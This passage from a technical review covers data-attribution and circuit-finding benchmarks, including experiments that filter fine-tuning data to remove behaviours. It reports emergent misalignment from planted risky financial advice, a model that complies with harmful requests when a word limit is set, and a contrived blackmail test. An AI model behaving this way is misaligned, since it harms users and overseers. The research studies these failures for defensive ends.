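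Repeated training would reduce the uncertainty about noise. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* used five starting points and kept the remaining sentences in the same order in each comparison. This required retraining 270 models, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours even though each model had only 67 million parameters.

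## Removing the data blamed for a behaviour: OLMo 3 fine-tuning

Sindlinger and colleagues decided in advance which sentences to remove. An engineer trying to remove an unwanted behaviour from a model usually can't do that, and would use an attribution method to choose the documents. Rosser and Lee tested this use in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They ranked about 25,000 fine-tuning documents by their estimated responsibility for a behaviour, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the model and measured the behaviour again. A method passes if removing the documents it ranks highest reduces the behaviour more than removing the same number of random documents.

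They compared four kinds of method:

- An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reads each document and scores it from -5 to 5 for how strongly it might encourage the behaviour, even if its topic is unrelated.
- A probe is a simple classifier of the model's internal activity. Another language model writes some responses that show the behaviour and some that show its opposite, and a logistic regression finds the direction $w$ that separates them. A document $x$ scores $w\cdot(h(x)-\mu)/\lVert w\rVert$, where $h(x)$ is the average activity on that document and $\mu$ the average over all training documents.
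- The activation method measures how fine-tuning changes the activity. It averages this change over prompts that bring out the behaviour, then scores each document by how far its own change points in the same direction.
- EK-FAC is the influence function approximation from the earlier benchmarks.

### A control with planted documents

Before looking at natural behaviours, Rosser and Lee checked that the methods could find documents known to be harmful. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Fine-tuning on the mixture causes emergent misalignment, in which harmful training in one narrow field makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They used each method to remove 6,000 documents, then retrained the model, sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions, and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

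| Documents chosen by | Planted documents removed | Share of planted documents found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | – | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| The true labels | 6,000 | 100% | 0.00% |

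The judge did almost as well as the true labels. Its task was fairly easy, since any competent reader can recognise bad financial advice. With subtler data, the results would depend more on the judge's reliability.

EK-FAC found more planted documents than the activation method, but removing the documents it selected left about twice as much misalignment. With 800 answers per model, sampling alone would rarely produce the six-point gap between the two methods, although differences between training runs could also contribute. EK-FAC's 1.8-point advantage over random removal could easily be chance. Ranking methods by how many planted documents they find can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by how much of the documents' effect they remove.

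One likely reason is that documents with the same label differ in how strongly they affect the model. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half was planted documents containing extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or maths mistakes. Training on only the 10% to 20% of documents that attribution ranked highest could produce a model that a judge rated more "evil" than one trained on the full dataset. For insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset had an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and the model trained on the selected documents scored about ten times as high. A method can therefore find most of the planted documents but miss the few that cause most of the harm.

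### Attribution to a concept

Kowal and colleagues also propose a different kind of query. An ordinary influence function starts from the loss on one particular answer, which ties the ranking to that answer's wording. Concept Influence starts from a direction $v$ in the model's internal activity that stands for a trait such as "evil". The direction can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. If $a(x)$ is the activity on a test text $x$, the strength of the trait is $f_v(x)=v\cdot a(x)$, and a training document $z$ scores

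$$\nabla f_v(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

In one example, a model gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The ordinary influence function attributed this answer to groups of training documents about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence attributed it to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, most of them from the planted half. When the researchers removed top-ranked documents and retrained, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets.

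The method is as slow as an ordinary influence function, taking about 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 documents. A faster approximation, which took 57 seconds, drops the Hessian and the gradients and scores a document by $v\cdot a(z)$. It worked well when the planted documents resembled the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions, but sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes. A wrong sum doesn't resemble a trait such as evil, so a score based on resemblance can miss its effect on the model.

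### Seven natural behaviours

For the main experiment, Rosser and Lee started from OLMo 3 7B, an open language model whose training data are public. They took the version that had finished mid-training, a stage with 100 billion tokens of mostly maths, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They then fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on a 1% sample of the model's official fine-tuning data. They chose seven behaviours that became stronger:

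- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers to 100 questions for each behaviour.

Removing the top 10% of documents generally did no better than random removal, except for refusal. Removing 25% gave the same overall result. The phrase about valid feelings is the most surprising case. Only about 50 documents (0.2%) combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Each method removed 2,500 documents, yet the retrained models used the phrase as often as before.

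The only apparent success besides refusal came when the probe chose documents for ethical frameworks. But that retrained model also resembled the original model on every other behaviour, so the fine-tuning had probably failed as a whole. A benchmark that measured only the target behaviour would have counted this as a success for the probe.

Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone. Six of the seven behaviours still appeared, though bold text and validation of feelings were weaker. Coding problems have little to do with politics or users' feelings, so documents about these subjects can't be necessary for those six behaviours. The seventh, refusal, did not increase at all, but it returned when the researchers added the documents that the judge or the probe had ranked in the top 25% for refusal. Adding random conversations instead would show whether refusal depends on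 those particular documents or returns with any ordinary chat data.

Bold text allows an even simpler test, because a program can find every instance of it. Rosser and Lee deleted the bold markers from the training data and retrained, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. This result is less secure than the others, because a commenter on the post reported a quick replication, done with Claude's help, in which removing bold text from the right documents did reduce its use in answers. The commenter understood the original test to have changed only the coding data, whereas the post describes removing the markers from the training data in general. In the replication, 69% of the starting model's answers contained bold text, compared with 29% in the original experiment, which leaves a much smaller increase to explain. The commenter warned that different questions or other subtle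 errors could be responsible.

### Was there anything to remove?

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through faint signals spread over nearly all the documents, so that no filter can isolate the signals. Or the model may already have learned the behaviours in mid-training as parts of an assistant's character, which fine-tuning on almost any conversation brings out.

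Several checks suggest that the character was already there before fine-tuning. OLMo 3's mid-training data include an earlier collection of assistant conversations that its developers reused for fine-tuning. The model gave a usable assistant's answer 14.5% of the time before fine-tuning and 49% afterwards. When the researchers began the model's reasoning with "Okay," or counted only usable answers, the difference between the two models shrank for every behaviour and disappeared for some. In another test, they cut off the official fine-tuned model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had both models continue them. Most of the behaviours were already present before fine-tuning, but refusal and validation of feelings seemed to be new.

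If a model already had a habit before fine-tuning, it didn't learn it from the fine-tuning documents. Removing the documents ranked highest by even a perfect attribution method would then work no better than removing random ones. The failure is therefore good evidence that filtering this dataset won't remove these behaviours, but weak evidence that the rankings were wrong.

Validation of feelings fits this account less well, because fine-tuning apparently taught it and filtering still failed. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated part of the experiment, starting from a version of OLMo 3 that had not gone through mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better there, especially for validation of feelings with 10% of the data removed. However, models that scored lower on a behaviour often scored lower as assistants too, so some of the improvement may again come from poorer fine-tuning. Their own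 fine-tuned model also only roughly matches the official one, which gives usable answers 98% of the time.

### The right documents and the wrong change

Removal may also be too weak a change to show whether an attribution method identified the right data. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this by altering the same examples in different ways. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples of four open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, by influence on the models' tendency to decline unanswerable questions, then selected 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses to teach the models to decline or to answer changed the models' behaviour substantially more than rewriting random examples did.

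The researchers repeated the test on OLMo 2 7B, this time for refusal of harmful requests. The table gives scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where a higher score is safer. The unmodified model scored 0.841.

| Change to the selected examples | Examples ranked as most supportive of refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Given double weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
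| Responses rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Responses rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

EK-FAC's choices look worse than random ones in the deletion test, but the last row suggests that its ranking did contain information about refusal. On another set of harmful requests, however, rewriting random examples to comply did almost as much damage as rewriting the chosen ones (0.346 and 0.334). Rewriting also teaches the model something new, so the test can be used to find examples that are effective to rewrite when changing a behaviour, but not to determine whether the original responses caused it.

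Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) reports a similar contrast between dropping and replacing responses. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's data, with responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The resulting model often doubted that the year was 2026. For 734 of the prompts, at least one of the available responses mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to those prompts with OLMo's original ones removed the doubts, but dropping the prompts changed almost nothing. The researchers found the same for blackmail in a contrived test, using 540 prompts that involved role-play. They suggest that the remaining Gemini responses are consistent with the behaviour and make up for the dropped ones, whereas OLMo's responses train the model to behave differently.

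A simple model shows why the size of the responsible set matters so much. Suppose that a behaviour appears whenever at least $m$ of the $K$ documents capable of producing it remain in the training set. A perfect ranking that removes $r$ of them stops the behaviour only if

$$K-r<m.$$

If any 100 of 300 documents are enough to produce refusal, removing 201 of the 300 will prevent it. If any 2,000 of all 25,000 documents are enough to bring out an assistant's character, an engineer would have to remove more than 23,000. In the second case, removing the top-ranked 10% would have the same result as removing a random 10%, however good the ranking. Real behaviours vary in strength instead of switching on at a threshold, but the same difficulty arises whenever the remaining documents can make up for those removed.

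### A harmful habit that filtering reduced

Filtering worked much better in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri. They studied the preference training of OLMo 2 7B, which uses prompts that each have an accepted and a rejected response, and makes the accepted one more likely relative to the other. After this training, the model complied with certain harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction. For example, it refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but wrote it in 95% of attempts when the request set a limit of 50 words. The version from just before preference training refused the request with or without the limit.

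The researchers found 150 requests that reliably brought out this difference. For each one, they subtracted the internal activity on the earlier model's refusal from the activity on the later model's harmful answer, then averaged the results to get a direction $v$. They scored each training pair by

$$\cos\big(v,\;h(\text{accepted})-h(\text{rejected})\big),$$

where $h$ is the average activity on a response. Pushing the earlier model's activity along $v$ made it comply with harmful requests, but only when a formatting instruction was present. This suggests that the direction captured the particular habit and not harmfulness in general. The top-ranked pairs were mostly prompts for explicit or insulting material in which the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused.

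Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, out of 378,000, and retraining reduced harmful answers to 120 test prompts by 63%. Removing pairs chosen by an LLM judge or a gradient method reduced them less, though both did better than the probe at the smallest removal, 3,000 pairs. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels of the probe's 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%, with slightly worse maths performance. The data came from 20 language models, and removing every pair that involved any of four of them reduced harmful answers by 84%. This removes far more data, about 37% of the pairs if all 20 models had contributed equally, so it does not show that the source model is a better guide than the probe.

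The disagreement with Rosser and Lee is smaller than it first appears. The harmful habit Goodfire studied is a failure to refuse, and refusal was the one behaviour Rosser and Lee could reliably filter. In both cases, the model first learned the behaviour at the stage of training under study, from a limited part of the data. The habit in OLMo 2 also depended on preference pairs that rewarded what the developers wanted to prevent, so removing them left other pairs that taught the model to refuse. Preference data may also make the responsible examples easier to find, because subtracting one response from the other cancels much of what they share, such as the topic.

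Luo and colleagues' result for refusal is harder to reconcile with the others, since deleting examples barely changed how often the model refused. They removed only 2.5% of the data, chosen by EK-FAC, while Rosser and Lee removed at least four times that share and had their best results with probes and judges. Running all the methods on both datasets with the same amounts removed would separate these explanations, but nobody has done this yet.

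Natural data can also contain a small harmful part that nobody planted. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a public collection of conversations, 2% to 3% of which were toxic. This raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. When they fine-tuned on only the 5% of the data that the lower-compute version of their method ranked safest, the evil score was 0.8 and the instruction-following score was still 67. The harm was slight even with all the data, and some of the reduction may come from training on less data.

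### Usefulness as the test

If the aim is to improve a model, it may not matter whether an attribution score agrees with an answer key. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge attribution by its value for decisions about training data. In their view, attribution should identify a property that useful or harmful documents share, and developers should turn it into a rule for choosing new data. They don't propose simply removing or repeating the highest-scoring documents, because data that helped a model learn something may add little once the model knows it, and other data may become useful only later.

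Matlin and colleagues' best argument is that a ranking applies only to the training run it came from, while a property can be tested on other data and other models. They illustrate this with work by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language. Removing the 10% of documents that influence functions ranked highest cut a small model's toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half cut it by a third but damaged the model's general ability. The document scores reflected common function words and stray tokens in harmless text as well as toxic passages. Coalson and colleagues then penalised only dense clusters of high-scoring tokens during training, which made up about 2% of all tokens. Toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion parameters, even though the scores came from a model with 160 million.

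The proposal fails if rules derived from attribution don't beat cheaper ones, such as a text classifier, on new data and at the same total cost, including the cost of finding the rule. The toxicity result is incomplete because the larger models trained on the same text rather than new data, and the comparison left out the cost of the influence scores. Goodfire's costs need the same scrutiny. Scoring the training set took about \$30 with the probe and \$500 with the judge, but the \$30 excludes building the probe. The researchers also generated and graded about 3.2 million responses to find the 150 requests.

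The main objection, which Matlin and colleagues acknowledge, is that a method can choose useful data to remove without correctly explaining the behaviour. In the finance control, the LLM judge gave the best result without access to the trained model. It chose what to remove by identifying bad advice, and would have given the documents the same scores even if the model had learned nothing from them. An auditor who has to explain why the model misbehaves cannot accept this limitation, though someone who only wants a safer model can.

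A correct explanation can also be useless for filtering. If 25,000 documents each contribute a little to a model's habit of presenting both sides, a method that gives them all the same score is correct, but its scores don't help decide which documents to remove first.

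## Models with known circuits: InterpBench and the ranking of circuits

Retraining can test claims about training documents, but not claims about which parts of a finished model produce its output. To know the correct circuit in advance, researchers can build a model around a mechanism they choose, much as CATT's builders chose the facts their models would learn.

### From a program to a transformer

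*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that does this without training. It takes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer, and calculates parameters that make a transformer carry out the program. RASP operations that apply a function to each position in the text separately become MLPs, the parts of transformer layers that process each position by itself. Operations that select some positions and average their values become attention heads.

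One of the example programs, `frac_prevs`, calculates at each position what share of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", it works like this:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this letter "x"? (first MLP) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average so far (second attention layer) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled model has two attention layers and two MLPs, because the architecture alternates between them, but the first attention layer and the second MLP do nothing. The correct circuit is therefore the first MLP and one head in the second attention layer.

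Unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights, and each variable has its own dimensions of the model's internal activity. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the variables into fewer dimensions. The `frac_prevs` model worked almost as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed model for sorting also gave nearly perfect answers, but it encoded each item's target position as a single number, whereas the original had a separate dimension for each position. The program therefore no longer described exactly how the model worked.

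### Training a model to follow the program

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains ordinary transformers to compute in the same way as a given program. The benchmark has 86 small models: 85 follow Tracr programs, and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2.

The training works by swapping activity between inputs. For `frac_prevs`, the correct output for "xac" is 1, 1/2, 1/3. If we run the program on "xac" but replace the result of its first step with the result for "axx", which is 0, 1, 1, the output becomes 0, 1/2, 2/3. Gupta and colleagues make the same swap in the MLP they assigned to this step, and penalise the transformer if its output differs from 0, 1/2, 2/3. They also swap the activity of components with no assigned role, and penalise any change from 1, 1/2, 1/3. A third penalty covers wrong answers when nothing is swapped.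 They added the penalty for unassigned components to an existing method. Without this penalty, those components often influenced the output, so the intended circuit was not the whole mechanism.

This answer key is correct for only some kinds of ablation. The extra penalty applies only when a swap changes the output, so a component outside the circuit can add the same constant on every input without being penalized. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components' activity with activity from other inputs, or with an average, only components in the circuit mattered, but when they replaced it with zero, components outside the circuit mattered too.

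Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the models to compare methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC tests connections one by one and drops those whose removal barely changes the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each removal from gradients, and EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several points. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches parts of the model on or off. ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing, although earlier tests on circuits found by hand had not shown a clear difference between the two. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly.

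The result for EAP may be due more to the models than to the method. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap in the validation data gave the right output. CATT's overtrained models caused similar problems for gradient methods.

### Scoring circuits without a key

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare circuit methods on ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. One of the tasks is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Nobody has a complete answer key for these models, so the benchmark scores circuits by faithfulness. It keeps the circuit $C$ and replaces everything else with the model's activity on a related prompt, usually one with a different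 answer. If $m$ is how strongly the output favours the original answer over the other one, faithfulness is

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. For example, if $m$ is 3 for the full model, -1 with everything replaced and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3/4.

A larger circuit usually has an advantage, so Mueller and colleagues calculated $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The circuit-model distance is the area between the resulting curve and the line $f=1$, so 0 is the best score. They also trained one model in the InterpBench style to perform IOI with a known circuit, which let them measure the chance that a method scores a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it.

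| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, IOI (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5, IOI (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Replacing each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Replacing connections one at a time was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Information flow routes, which measures the similarity between one component's output and another's input, matched one version of EAP-IG on the known circuit but was far behind on the trained models. These disagreements are only weak evidence, because the known-circuit scores in the first column come from a single small model, on which random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5.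 Replacing connections one at a time is also slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, and it cannot detect connections that matter only in combination.

### What to put in place of the missing parts

A faithfulness score also depends on the kind of ablation. Resampling replaces activity with activity from another prompt. The model does produce such activity, but in the IOI task it may carry information about the wrong names. Mean replacement averages out the individual names but keeps what the prompts have in common. Zero replacement removes that too, even if later components depend on it.

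Researchers also choose whether to replace whole components or single connections, and at which positions in the text. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six such choices. No two of the published circuit studies it compares made all six in the same way.

### When the more faithful circuit is worse

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the more faithful of two circuits is also the one that better reproduces the model's answers. They compared only circuits of equal size. Their main measure of faithfulness is how close the circuit's output probabilities $p_S$ are to the full model's $p_M$ on 100 prompts:

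$$F(S)=-\frac{1}{100}\sum_x D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_S(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The second measure, $Q$, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts. For Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete a range of years, $Q$ is instead how often the second year is later than the first. $Q$ always uses resampling, even when $F$ uses a different replacement. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower $Q$ has the higher $F$.

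Geng and colleagues started with published circuits for four tasks in trained models, plus ten InterpBench circuits. They made variants of each circuit by swapping some of its components, from just one up to 75% of them, for components outside the circuit. The table shows how many pairs of variants in the trained models were ranked in the wrong order by faithfulness. The numbers in brackets are the average loss in $Q$, in percentage points, from choosing the more faithful circuit in those pairs.

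| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring (completing code documentation) | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On Greater-Than, replacing activations with zeros instead of resampled values raised the error rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, so choosing the more faithful circuit was no better than choosing at random.

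The team then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method found. Edge-SP is subnetwork probing applied to connections.

| Discovery method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

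With resampling, faithfulness misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method. Two other ways of calculating faithfulness, based on the gap between right and wrong answers, had similar error rates.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit depend on signals from outside it, so replacing those signals changes the inputs to the parts being tested. A circuit may then score highly because it works well with the replacements, rather than because it does what the full model normally does.

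To test this account, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's original signals outside the circuits. They tried up to 50 random sets of signals for each pair, and counted a repair only if the same set corrected the ranking on both groups of prompts. This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals, typically the inputs to a single component, was enough.

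### Is the replacement to blame?

With resampling, $F$ and $Q$ measure the circuit under the same kind of replacement, so some of their disagreement must come from what they measure. Suppose that the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.52 and "John" 0.48. Circuit A gives "Mary" 0.70, and circuit B gives it 0.48. Only A has the same top name as the model, but B's probabilities are much closer to the model's, with a divergence of 0.003 compared with 0.071 for A. On this prompt, $F$ correctly ranks B higher, and $Q$ correctly ranks A higher.

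Chance probably explains more of the errors. In the resampling column, the discovery methods lose 0.9 to 2.0 points on average, and one point of $Q$ is one prompt out of 100. Circuits found by the same method also tend to be about equally good. On Greater-Than, for example, EAP-IG's circuits had an average $Q$ of 99.7%. Another 100 prompts might reverse many of these close comparisons. To find out how many, Geng and colleagues could rank the circuits by their answers on the first group of prompts and count how many comparisons reverse on the second group.

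The errors with mean and zero replacement are often too large for this explanation. However, they depend on the choice of resampling for $Q$. A circuit that does badly with resampled signals might do well with zeros, and would then be the better circuit if $Q$ also used zeros. Some independent evidence supports $Q$. The known InterpBench circuits scored between 97% and 100% on it, and the average for the IOI circuit fell from 99% to 48% as the researchers exchanged more of its parts. But the published Docstring circuit reproduced the model's answers only 34% of the time, and several discovery methods found circuits with higher averages. For that task, either the published circuit is incomplete or $Q$ is too strict.

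Zero replacement also causes errors in InterpBench. In one of its models, faithfulness with zero replacement misranked the known circuit and a variant in 72% of comparisons, with an average loss of 61 points. We should expect such errors because the training allows parts outside the circuit to supply constants, and replacing those parts with zeros removes the constants. The result is a good example of context distortion but weak evidence about models trained in the usual way. The Greater-Than result is stronger evidence about those models because it comes from GPT-2.

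The 96 repairs are weaker evidence than they appear. If each random set of signals had only a one in ten chance of reversing a ranking, independently of the others, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 99.5% of the time. We therefore need to know how often the same search would reverse a correct ranking. The restored signals may also perform part of the computation that the circuit should perform by itself, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment does show that small changes to the surroundings can change which circuit looks better.

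They also acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them. A high $Q$ therefore wouldn't prove that a circuit is the right one, and there may not be a single right circuit.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit could be explained in terms of logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations,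 so a large model that has to use its parts efficiently might have fewer alternatives per task. Méloux and colleagues caution that results from such small networks may not apply to language models.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits that perform IOI when everything else is set to zero, with a penalty for reusing connections from earlier circuits. Two of the circuits they found, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each had an accuracy of 100% but shared only 96 connections. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

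This is good evidence that no single set of connections is the circuit for IOI. Chen and colleagues also argue that there is no essential core, but their results are mixed on that point. In 20 runs without the penalty, 20 connections appeared in every circuit, whereas chance alone would leave none. Starting from connections common to many circuits, they found three that alone were enough for an accuracy of 86.7%. Removing any one of the three from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two lowered its accuracy to about 31%. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier cut their average accuracy to 52%, about as good as guessing between two names. A new search that had to avoid all three found circuits with an accuracy above 80% only when the researchers separated the sentences by the order of the names.

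The three-connection circuit also shows how zero replacement can create an artificial solution, one that the full model may not use. The circuit's only attention head receives information about what to copy but none about where to look, so it should weight all positions in the sentence equally. The wrong name occurs twice and the right name once, so if the head lowers the probability of the words it reads, it lowers the wrong name's probability more, and the circuit can pick the right name.

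Chen and colleagues criticise Tracr, InterpBench and MIB for assuming that each task has one correct circuit. The objection is weaker for InterpBench, because its training suppresses the influence of components outside the intended circuit, at least under resampling. MIB's faithfulness score does not require a unique circuit, since two different circuits can both score well. A good score therefore shows only that a circuit is sufficient under that test, and the model may have other ways to produce the answer.

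The search procedure can affect which circuit a researcher finds. ACDC checks the attention heads in each layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues shuffled the order and kept every other setting the same. The resulting circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 connections appeared in all of them.

Claims about shared circuits also depend on how researchers compare the circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model and from one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero, taking the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit. Many heads were tied. When the procedure broke ties by the order in which the heads were listed, the average overlap between the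 two sets (shared heads as a fraction of all heads in either set) was 0.67, which would suggest that the models use many of the same heads. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.03.

Some of their other conclusions were more stable. Their ranking of three training conditions by circuit size stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or changed how the circuits represented attention. Sheng and Fu recommend that studies report the extraction rule, the tie-breaking method and a random baseline. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether similar circuits in two models reflect a shared mechanism or only the way their components are numbered.

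### From built models to trained ones

A method that fails on InterpBench can still score well on a larger model. Plain EAP did poorly on InterpBench, perhaps because of the unusually small gradients, but came close to the best score on GPT-2 in MIB. This is a counterexample to Gupta and colleagues' argument that InterpBench is a worst-case analysis, because a method that fails on such simple models will not give faithful results on large ones. Lindner and colleagues propose more modestly that compiled models are a minimum bar, so that passing is necessary but not sufficient. Even that holds only if the failure does not come from how researchers built the model.

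Good results on InterpBench are also hard to generalize, because its models are small and perform one task each, whereas a language model uses the same components for many tasks. In the experiment with discovery methods, faithfulness misranked 18.0% of pairs in the trained models under resampling, versus 8.7% in InterpBench. The rates were 27.6% versus 12.0% with mean replacement, and 41.2% versus 28.9% with zero replacement. The tasks and sets of circuits also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to training alone, but InterpBench may well underestimate error rates in ordinary models.

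InterpBench has also been used to test tools that explain what each part of a circuit does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, labelled the 163 components of 84 InterpBench circuits with their roles in the original programs. In `frac_prevs`, for example, the first MLP is an "indicator" and the attention head an "aggregator". They then gave AI agents the circuits and let them run experiments to work out the roles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right label for 79% of the components, but two language models graded its written descriptions and gave them only 58% of the possible credit.

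Khan and colleagues also tried the agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, which nobody had trained to follow a program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one circuit, and the answer key comes from an earlier human analysis instead of a known program. If that analysis was in the agents' training data, they may have memorized some of the answers.

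## Sparse autoencoder features: synthetic features, random networks and judged explanations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks down a language model's activity into a few active features. In an InterpBench circuit, the original program determines what each component does, but nothing comparable determines the roles of SAE features in an ordinary language model. Checking whether these features match anything the model represents would require a list of what it represents, and training a model doesn't produce one.

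The activity alone doesn't show which features a model has either. Suppose the model represents "Polish" as the direction (1, 0) and "city" as (0, 1), so that a mention of Warsaw produces the activity (1, 1). An SAE with both directions rebuilds this perfectly with two active features, at a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. An SAE with a single "Polish city" direction, (0.71, 0.71), also rebuilds it perfectly, with one active feature and a penalty of 1.41. The second SAE has the lower training loss, although the model has no "Polish city" feature. In practice, SAEs trained on the same data from different starting points share only about 30% of their features, according to a finding cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026).

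### Stand-ins for the missing list

The simplest substitutes measure how well the SAE does its own job. Explained variance compares the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with always guessing the average activity $\bar{x}$:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Sparsity is the average number of active features. The Warsaw example shows that an SAE can do well on both and still have the wrong features.

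Researchers therefore also test what the features are good for. The standard suite is SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025. Its main tests of overall quality are:

- Sparse probing picks the few features that best separate texts with some property, such as their language, and trains a simple classifier on them.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which all doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the features most associated with gender.
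- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features that matter most for recognising one profession and checks whether classifiers for other professions still work.
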